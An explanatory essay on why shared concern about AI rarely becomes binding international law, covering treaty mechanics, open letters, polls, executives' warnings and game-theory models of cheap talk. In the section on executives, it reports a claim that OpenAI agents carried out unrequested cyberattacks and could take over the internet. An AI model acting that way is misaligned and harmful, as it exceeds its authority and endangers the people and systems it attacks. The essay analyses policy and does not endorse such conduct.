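# Why shared concern about AI rarely becomes binding international rules

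## What makes an international agreement binding

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a subject of diplomacy for more than a decade. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2023 they have also held summits on the dangers of AI more generally. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The declaration created no legal duties, and the same is true of almost everything states have agreed internationally about the risks of AI.

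Governments have expressed much alarm about AI but have made little international law about it, for several possible reasons. They may be less worried than they sound. They may be worried but expect their rivals to cheat, or a few powerful states may be blocking what most of the others want. Choosing between these explanations requires some terms from international law.

A binding agreement creates legal obligations for the states that consent to it. A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, is a public promise that creates no legal obligation. An agreement's legal status does not determine whether states comply with it, since governments sometimes break treaties and sometimes honour declarations.

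### From concern to a working rule

Eight steps lead from a worry to a rule that changes what people do:

1. Governments, scientists or companies state a concern in public.
2. A body with the authority to do so issues a mandate, a decision that tells negotiators what to produce and by when. Without one, talks remain discussion.
3. Diplomats negotiate a text.
4. The negotiating states adopt the text. This settles the wording and as yet binds nobody to it.
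5. Individual states ratify. Each one formally declares its consent, in many countries after a vote in parliament.
6. The treaty enters into force once states have met the conditions they wrote into it, often a minimum number of ratifications.
7. The parties write its requirements into domestic law, so that they reach companies, laboratories and armed forces.
8. Somebody behaves differently.

The later steps can be slow even when the subject is uncontroversial. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for making treaties, opened for signature in May 1969. Britain ratified it in June 1971. It did not enter into force until January 1980, according to the title page of the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980).

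Shared concern can fail to become a binding rule at three gaps. One is the concern-to-mandate gap, where states agree that something is dangerous but not that anyone should negotiate a rule about it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how wide this gap can be. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that states gave the group of government experts leading the talks a mandate for 2024–26 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the instrument should be binding.

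The mandate-to-text gap covers cases where negotiators have their instructions but no treaty comes into force. They may fail to agree on wording or settle for a political commitment. The gap also includes treaties that diplomats adopt but parliaments do not ratify.

A treaty fails at the text-to-behaviour gap when it is in force but changes little. A party may pass no domestic law, or pass one and ignore it. A treaty may also require only what its parties were going to do anyway, in which case they can comply perfectly without the treaty having any effect. Such a treaty has no depth, the usual term for how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

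### Consent

International law has no legislature that can impose a treaty on an unwilling state, so a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". An agreement's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a treaty, since a "protocol", a "covenant" and a "convention" can all be treaties.

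An international agreement is binding if the parties intended to create legal obligations. When they do not state their intent, lawyers infer it from the form of the text, the nature of the promises and the history of the negotiations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) add in *The Concept of Legalization* that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. States that want no legal duty therefore often say so explicitly. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, they specified that the document could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. In 1992 they put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of a statement on forests.

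Signature alone binds a state if the negotiators agreed that it should. If they agreed on ratification instead, a state that has only signed just has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. Once the treaty is in force for a state, the state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A treaty does not bind a state that never consented to it. The main qualification is that a rule that begins in a treaty can come to bind such states if it becomes part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as law through their practice.

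Binding agreements have no police force to enforce them. A state harmed by a breach can demand reparation, go to a court if both sides have accepted one, or retaliate in proportion, for example by withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. Abbott and colleagues add that once a rule is law, a government that wants to depart from it has to argue about the text and its exceptions, because appealing only to interest or power is no longer legitimate.

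### Obligation, precision and delegation

A court treats a text as either binding or not, but agreements differ in more ways than that. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, proposed describing them along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is the degree to which the rules unambiguously define what the parties must or must not do. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized others, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. "Hard law" is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. "Soft law" covers the many weaker combinations.

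The dimensions vary independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons binds its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but this duty is so general that a breach is hard to establish. Agenda 21, the programme that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, is long and detailed but deliberately not binding.

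The Bletchley Declaration and the Chemical Weapons Convention are near opposite ends of all three scales. The entries for the convention are based on the article-by-article summary by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The countries "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". The text has no clause on ratification or entry into force. | High. States consent through ratification or accession and take on general obligations under Article I. They keep a right to withdraw. |
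| Precision | Low. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualifies the promises five times. The one forward date is a hope of meeting again in 2024. | High. Article II contains definitions and criteria. Each party must submit declarations within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for it. |
| Delegation | Low. The countries plan to work through "existing international fora" and give no body authority over them. | Fairly high. A standing organisation implements the treaty, which has an industry verification regime and procedures for fact-finding, disputes and sanctions. |

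The Bletchley text belongs on the second-lowest rung of the obligation scale, with recommendations and guidelines. The lowest rung is for texts that expressly deny any legal intent, and the Bletchley text contains no such denial. Its form and vagueness still suggest that it is not binding. According to the US State Department's manual, which Abbott and colleagues cite, very general undertakings without criteria for performance are often a sign that the parties meant to avoid legal obligation. The text's promise to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" fits that description well.

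The convention does not reach the highest level of delegation, which is reserved for courts with general jurisdiction, binding decisions and direct access for private parties. The OPCW is not a court, but it still places the convention well above the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Abbott and colleagues score as low on delegation.

The dimensions measure a rule's legal form, not how demanding its content is or whether anyone complies, so a rule can score high without being good. A declaration and a treaty with the same wording would still be different instruments. A precise rule also doesn't always constrain behavior more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. These drivers would slow down for the vague instruction but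 not for a precise limit of 55.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

Negotiators also need a rule for deciding when they have agreed. Under majority voting, a text passes if enough states vote for it. Under unanimity, every state must agree. Consensus is less demanding than unanimity, because a text passes without a vote as long as no state objects. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, a state may dislike parts of a text, let it through, and explain its reservations afterwards. But if 192 members accept a text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus.

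The power of a single objecting state depends on whether the other states can outvote it. In the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, an objector can force a vote and then lose it. The Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, but it can always fall back on a majority vote. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision.

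The Vienna Convention sets two default rules for adopting a treaty's text. Generally, all the states that drew up the text must agree to it. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 150 states vote, 100 can adopt the treaty against the wishes of the other 50, but it will bind only the states that choose to ratify it. Majority voting helps states get from a mandate to negotiate to an agreed text, at the risk of leaving out the countries whose behaviour matters most. Consensus keeps those countries in the negotiations and gives each of them a veto. Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns that consensus at the UN risks reducing agreements on AI to the lowest common denominator.

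States sometimes accept weaker obligations to keep a veto from blocking an agreement. When Britain opposed a social charter in the European Community, the other members avoided the unanimity requirement by adopting a less binding text, which they meant to guide later legislation.

General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states, however large the majority. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter the Assembly "may make recommendations", so a state that votes for a resolution is supporting a recommendation, not consenting to a treaty. If 160 states voted for a resolution calling for a ban on some weapon, the vote would create no legal obligation for them or for the other 33. The exceptions listed in the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)* are mostly internal business: the UN's regular budget, elections to UN bodies, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members.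 Outside the Assembly, the Security Council can adopt binding resolutions.

Resolutions can still help states reach a treaty. The Assembly can use them to call meetings, as it did with a 2024 resolution that led to two days of consultations in New York on autonomous weapons. It can also set out norms that states later turn into law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but states went on to write many of its ideas into the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Some lawyers argue that certain resolutions express customary law from the day they are adopted, but that claim is hotly contested.

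### The case for agreements that do not bind

Declarations have some advantages over treaties, so not every one is a failed treaty. The most obvious advantage is speed. The Bletchley text was ready for release at a two-day summit and needed no parliament's approval. Declarations can also attract more participants, because governments that guard their sovereignty will often join a text that limits it only slightly. New Zealand could join the Bletchley list a year later without ratification.

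A political commitment is also easier to revise than a treaty. An amended treaty does not bind an existing party that declines to accept the changes, so the old and new rules may apply side by side. Ease of revision matters when nobody yet knows what the right rule is, and the countries at Bletchley wrote of AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change". A state that fears locking in a mistake may reasonably prefer to start with a loose commitment, learn from it and tighten it later. A binding text could allow for the uncertainty through broad duties or a right to withdraw, but the state would then have to win ratification for a rule whose meaning is still unsettled.

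Retaliation can make a binding agreement worse for the parties than a non-binding one, because it usually harms both sides, whereas damages in a lawsuit pass from one party to the other. Suppose each breach causes a joint loss of 10 units, and states break the non-binding version half the time. The expected loss is 5. Under a binding version, retaliation destroys a further 5 units per breach. If the threat of retaliation cuts the rate of breach only to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 6 (0.4 × 15), and the parties would be better off with the non-binding version. If it cuts the rate to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4.5, and the binding version is better. The argument therefore supports soft law only where making an agreement binding deters few breaches, or where retaliation is very destructive.

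The case against non-binding declarations is partly that they give a wronged state less recourse. A state can make legal claims and seek legal remedies when another breaks a treaty, but can only complain and apply political pressure when another breaks a declaration. A promise that can be broken with few consequences also gives others less reason to take risks of their own, such as holding back a technology that a rival may be developing. And a government that has signed a declaration can tell its public that it has acted, which may reduce demand for anything stronger.

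The weight of these objections depends on whether binding form changes what states do. Abbott and colleagues regarded that as unsettled, particularly for treaties without strong delegation. Their evidence that it does was indirect. States take great care over whether a text binds them, which suggests that states themselves believe it matters.

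## Surveys and open statements: how wide the concern is and what it commits people to

Thousands of scientists, executives and former officials have signed open letters warning about AI, and pollsters in several countries find majorities in favour of regulation. This counts against the idea that binding rules are lacking because few people want them. But signing a letter or answering a pollster commits people to very little, and those who do so are often worried about different dangers.

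### The main statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and that May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign, because it proposed no law and set no deadline. A signatory could support a treaty, oppose one, or go on building larger models without contradicting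 it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions, or "red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its lead organisers, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some signatories hold senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others work in China, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The organisers gave examples of possible red lines, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but endorsed none and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

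In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. The institute said more than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the launch. One scientist who signed stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one sought in 2023. The statement leaves open who would judge whether the conditions had been met, and whether the ban would take the form of a treaty or separate national laws.

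These lists show that the concern is shared by people with expertise and reputations to lose, in rival companies and rival countries. They can't show how common a view is, because people choose to sign, organisers approach people they expect to agree, and nobody publishes the number who declined.

### What came of the requests

Governments are going to miss the red-lines deadline. A year after the launch, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The statement reports one advance, which is that more than 27 heads of state and government had signed a call that week for AI to remain under human control. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European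 Commission backed the call when the Dutch government published it on 22 September. They wanted mandatory testing of the most capable models and possibly an international oversight body.

AI Safety Connect and its partners welcomed the leaders' call and asked all governments to "open negotiations" on thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. The campaigners were still asking for talks to begin three months before their deadline. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if states met his timetable, the framework could arrive almost a year after the campaigners' deadline, and he did not specify that it should be binding.

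The people making the request have changed. The organisers of the red-lines call advertised the support of 11 former heads of state and ministers, who can no longer instruct diplomats. The leaders who signed in September 2026 were in office and could have proposed a negotiating mandate themselves, but they issued a call instead, which commits them to less.

The proposed ban on superintelligence has made less progress. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause, but President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. In September 2026, several leaders spoke at the UN about reining in the race to superintelligence. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

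### One alarm, several dangers

Counting everyone who has warned about AI overstates the support for any particular rule, because people warn of different dangers and propose different remedies.

| Who spoke | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 sentence | Human extinction | None specified |
| Signatories of the red-lines call, 2025 | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment, rights violations, loss of control | International prohibitions with enforcement |
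| Signatories of the superintelligence statement, 2025 | Disempowerment, lost liberties, national security risks, possibly extinction | A ban on development until two conditions hold |
| Volker Türk, UN human rights chief, September 2026 | A handful of men with almost unlimited power over AI, as well as existential risk | Agreed international red lines |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI agents out of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Slower progress, outside evaluators, coordination among democracies and, where possible, with authoritarian states |
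| Participants at the Bridgetown AI safety summit, November 2026 | Uncontrolled frontier models, weak institutions and little computing power in the Global South | Human control of frontier models, more investment, shared computing |

Some of these remedies conflict. Türk's complaint was partly about who controls the technology, Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A plan to slow everyone down while a few American companies keep their lead would do little about that. Amodei wrote in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that all countries, not just the leading ones, should get the chance to develop and use AI as they see fit. The Bridgetown Call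 to Action, issued at a summit on AI safety, urged governments and companies to spend more on AI capacity in poorer countries, Xinhua reported. Mottley and Amodei both want AI under human control, but they would probably propose very different agreements.

Others object to the focus on existential risk. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that it pushes aside harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Somebody who shares her view might answer "very concerned" in a poll and want a treaty on weapons but have no interest in one on superintelligence.

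The organisers of the red-lines call got around this problem by not specifying what the red lines are. They recommend red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", although Chatham House has warned that settling for the lowest common denominator is a danger of consensus diplomacy. Leaving the lines unspecified makes it easier to collect signatures, but it also means that the 300 signatures can't be counted as endorsements of any one prohibition.

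### Worry, support for rules and willingness to pay

Opinion polls reach people who never sign open letters. They are easy to misread, though, because people who worry about AI may not want a treaty, or may want one but be unwilling to make the sacrifices it would require.

Worry about AI varies widely by country and profession. In the Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 51 per cent of the American public were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. Pew's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), found that this share ranged from 50 per cent in the United States to 16 per cent in South Korea. It did not cover China, but an Ipsos poll reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought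 AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. These polls asked about everyday technology, so they give little indication of how many people in either country fear a catastrophe, and people who like current AI products may still want strict limits on future ones.

Researchers have answered more direct questions in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, conducted in 2023, before the recent surge in capabilities, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5 per cent. A separate group was asked only about the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome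 cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many of these numbers are better read as expressions of serious unease than as calculated forecasts.

Support for regulating AI is broader than worry about it. In Pew's American study, the public and experts had very different levels of concern, but more than half of each group feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. About 70 per cent said that AI needed regulation, and a majority expected international law to play a part. Of these results, the last comes closest to support for a treaty, but respondents were not choosing among actual treaties or deciding what their own country should give up.

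The Future of Life Institute released a poll of American adults alongside its superintelligence statement. According to figures quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, only 5 per cent supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". About 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe or never be developed. The second figure combines people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions with people who would never accept it, and these groups would want different treaties. The first figure is low partly because few people will endorse anything described as "unregulated". Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, particularly on subjects they have thought little about.

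Few pollsters mention the drawbacks of regulating AI. Gallup mentioned one in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. In that survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is better evidence than a question about regulation alone, because respondents had to choose between two things they might want. But "more slowly" is vague, and nobody had to accept an actual delay. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had specified a two-year delay to a cancer drug, or a Chinese lead in military AI.

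Even sincere support may not move a government if voters care more about something else. A senator can safely ignore an opinion that 70 per cent of voters hold if only 2 per cent vote on it. American politicians began to behave as though the issue mattered in September 2026, 51 days before the midterm elections. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Pollsters seldom survey the officials who would negotiate a treaty, so the best guide to their views is what their governments sign or refuse to sign.

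### Executives who warn and build

Some of the starkest warnings about AI come from the people building it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. By that evening, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its direction.

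Amodei set out three steps and committed Anthropic to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of which would be legally difficult without government help, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

One reading is that these executives sincerely want the whole industry to slow down, but that a company that does so alone would lose its place to a less careful rival. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they led by nine months, a twelve-month delay would put Chinese projects three months ahead.

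A more suspicious reading is that the companies want rules that favour them. A large laboratory can absorb the cost of audits that would put a small competitor out of business. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, it would show that their appeals were either an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning control of the rules by the firms subject to them, or an election-season ploy.

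The warnings may also be a form of marketing, since saying that a product could overrun the internet implies that it is very powerful. Quartz described an earlier warning by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly a "positioning statement". Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight while they needed capital ahead of stock market listings.

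Sacks's dare would give good evidence of sincerity if a company accepted it and slowed down alone at great sacrifice. A refusal would prove little, because a sincere executive trapped by competition would refuse too. It is more useful to look at what companies do when they can't blame competition or when a proposed rule would hurt them.

There is some evidence that the warnings are more than marketing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both decisions are expensive if they last, although an unsettled stock market is also a reason to postpone a listing. Amodei and Altman had also both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, long before any share sale was close, which counts somewhat against the marketing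 explanation. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in September 2026 to call for a pause, which is harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic does not support a pause, and in November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Companies have found it easiest to agree on measures they can control themselves. On 29 September, six of them joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei's November essay went further and outlined legislation with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A bill with specific numbers would help show whether a company mainly wants to burden its smaller rivals or is sincere but constrained by competition. In the first case it would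 have reason to support the audits and fight the speed limit, while in the second it should welcome a limit that also bound its competitors.

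## Models of talk: when a statement of concern carries information

A government that calls AI dangerous may believe it, or may just want its rivals to slow down. Listeners have to work out which, and game theorists have studied versions of this problem since the early 1980s. They start with cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what a listener believes. Most statements of concern about AI nearly fit this definition, partly because nobody can check how worried the signatories are.

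Such statements can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin argue that even when sending a message has no direct effect on the speaker, listeners act on it in ways that can help or hurt the speaker. A speaker who would suffer from a listener's mistake therefore has a reason to tell the truth.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much honesty survives when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. Suppose country A has secretly tested a new technology and learned how dangerous it is. Country B has not, and must decide how tightly to restrict its own programme. The standard version of the model has four steps:

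1. A learns the danger, θ, a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic). B knows only that every value is equally likely.
2. A sends B a message, which can be true or false and costs nothing.
3. B chooses a level of restriction, a, also between 0 and 1.
4. B loses (a − θ)², so it wants restrictions that exactly match the danger. A loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants restrictions that are stricter by b. This gap, b, is A's bias, and both countries know its size.

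A is biased in this case because an accident in B could harm A, but A gives up nothing when B adopts restrictions. A therefore wants B to be more careful than B would choose to be with the same information.

A cannot credibly report the exact danger. If B believed every number, A would add b to the truth. If B expected this and subtracted b, A would add 2b, and so on. But A can credibly say something vaguer. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own, A's message reveals only which of a few ranges the danger falls in.

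If b is 0.1, A can convey only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". B then sets restrictions at the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for the first message and 0.65 for the second. If the danger is exactly 0.3, A would ideally like restrictions of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of B's responses, so A doesn't care which message it sends. A prefers 0.15 if the danger is lower and 0.65 if it is higher. When the danger is below 0.3, A would still like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "above 0.3" would move B's restrictions further from what A wants.

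*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides by Wolitzky (2024), derives the general rule for the dividing lines: θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. With two ranges, the line falls at ½ − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that value or above, A can convey nothing. A can convey more detail when the two countries' interests are closer. If b is 0.05, for example, there is room for three ranges, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47.

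Even one dividing line is useful. With b at 0.1, it cuts B's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031.

Because A wants B to be careful, its reassurance is more precise (the danger is below 0.3) than its alarm (the danger is anywhere from 0.3 to 1). If A instead wanted B's rules to be looser, perhaps because it hoped to sell the technology there, the line would move to 0.7 and alarm would be the more precise message. A warning about AI should therefore carry more information when it comes from someone who would lose from the response. That is why it matters whether executives who call for regulation expect it to hurt them or their smaller competitors.

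Several speakers can sometimes convey more information than one. Wolitzky describes a case in which two informed speakers both tell the whole truth because the listener will respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike. This requires that such an action exists and that the speakers have not agreed on a story in advance. Rival laboratories that issue the same warning independently are closer to meeting the second requirement than ones that sign a joint letter.

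The model doesn't determine how large b is for any real government. It also assumes that both sides know b, but American and Chinese officials may have very different ideas of what the other side wants. The model always has another equilibrium, called "babbling", in which B ignores everything A says and A therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find babbling implausible between people who share a language and have no reason to lie to each other, but those conditions are more likely to hold between colleagues than between military rivals.

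### Promises of restraint

Diplomats also talk about what they intend to do. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for whether to believe such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if the speaker really meant to carry it out.

Suppose two countries are developing a dangerous technology and one promises, "We will show restraint if you do." Whether the promise is credible depends on the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each country's favourite outcome is for both to show restraint. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can catch rabbits alone. The table below gives Farrell and Rabin's payoffs with the choices relabelled, and country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

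| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A races | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

The promise fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. If B believed A and held back, A would race and get 8 instead of 7. A would also want B to believe the promise whether or not A meant to keep it. Talk alone can't help, although repeated dealings or outside enforcement can change the incentives.

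In the stag hunt the promise is self-committing, because A gets 9 by restraining alongside B and only 8 by racing. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if A secretly planned to race, it would still want B to restrain, which would give A 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that B should therefore ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring about cooperation. One reason to agree with them is that if A expects B to believe the promise, A does better by keeping it. Aumann's objection is strongest when A doubts that B will believe the promise.

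B still needs to be very confident that A will restrain. If p is the probability that A restrains, B's expected payoff is 9p from restraining and 7 + p from racing, so B should restrain only if p is above 87.5 per cent. The threshold is this high because a country that restrains alone gets nothing. If it got 6, perhaps because it could detect cheating early and catch up, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

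People who disagree about whether talks on AI are worthwhile often disagree about which payoff table applies. Someone who thinks the winner of the race would dominate the world will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks the winner would probably lose control of its own AI will see a stag hunt, or a game in which nobody should want to race at all. If evidence of danger convinces governments that winning is worth less than they thought, it can therefore move them into a game where promises are more credible.

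### How talk can stop an arms race

Real governments are unsure of each other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) adds this uncertainty to a stag hunt. Two countries decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. Each has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth μ and the other loses d, which is more than the highest possible cost of building.

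A country whose cost is below μ will build whatever the other does. All other countries would prefer that nobody built, but even a small chance of meeting one of these committed armers can make a race certain. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.5, so that 5 per cent of countries are committed armers. A country with a cost of 1 would prefer peace, but it will build because of the 5 per cent risk of losing 12. So will every other country with a cost up to about 1.1, which raises the risk to 11 per cent. Countries with slightly higher costs then build too, and the risk rises to 17 per cent, then 25, and eventually 100.

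Baliga and Sjöström prove that fear spreads in this way to every country if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of countries whose cost is at most c. They call this the multiplier condition.

They then let each country announce "dove" or "hawk" before it decides. The announcements are free and bind nobody. Since every country wants the other not to build, one might expect them all to say "dove", which would convey nothing. But Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the announcements are informative:

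| Type of country | Announcement | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs, including all committed armers) | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Builds unless the other country also said "hawk" |
| Normal | Dove | Builds only if the other country said "hawk" |

Normal countries say "dove" because saying "hawk" would draw them into more arms races. Very tough countries also say "dove", to lull the others into staying unarmed. Fairly tough countries care most about not being caught unprepared, and by saying "hawk" they at least learn what the other side will do. Their honesty stops fear from spreading, because a normal country that hears "dove" then has to worry only about the very tough countries, and it can accept that risk if they are rare enough.

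Committed armers have to be very rare, though. In the example above, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations shows that talk reduces the chance that both countries build from 100 per cent to about 30 per cent. The chance that neither builds is about 43 per cent, and in the remaining cases a very tough country arms alone against a trusting one. If μ is only 0.01, so that one country in 1,000 is a committed armer, the chance that both build falls to about 3 per cent and the chance that neither does rises to 85 per cent.

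Whether talk helps also depends on the source of the fear. It helps when countries doubt each other's motives. It does not help when the danger comes from false alarms, or when striking or arming first brings such a large advantage that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

That last condition is the most doubtful one for AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss claims that the first country to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over all its rivals, but they say it is not at all clear that this is possible. Governments act on what they believe, though, and if they believe it is possible, μ is enormous. The mathematics establishes that the size of μ matters but provides no evidence about how large leaders in Washington or Beijing think it is.

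Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the model with a few chosen historical cases, which can't test it. In 1912 Britain tried to avoid a battleship race through friendly talks, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but Hitler was an insincere dove who never intended to keep the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty.

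### Demands that cost nothing

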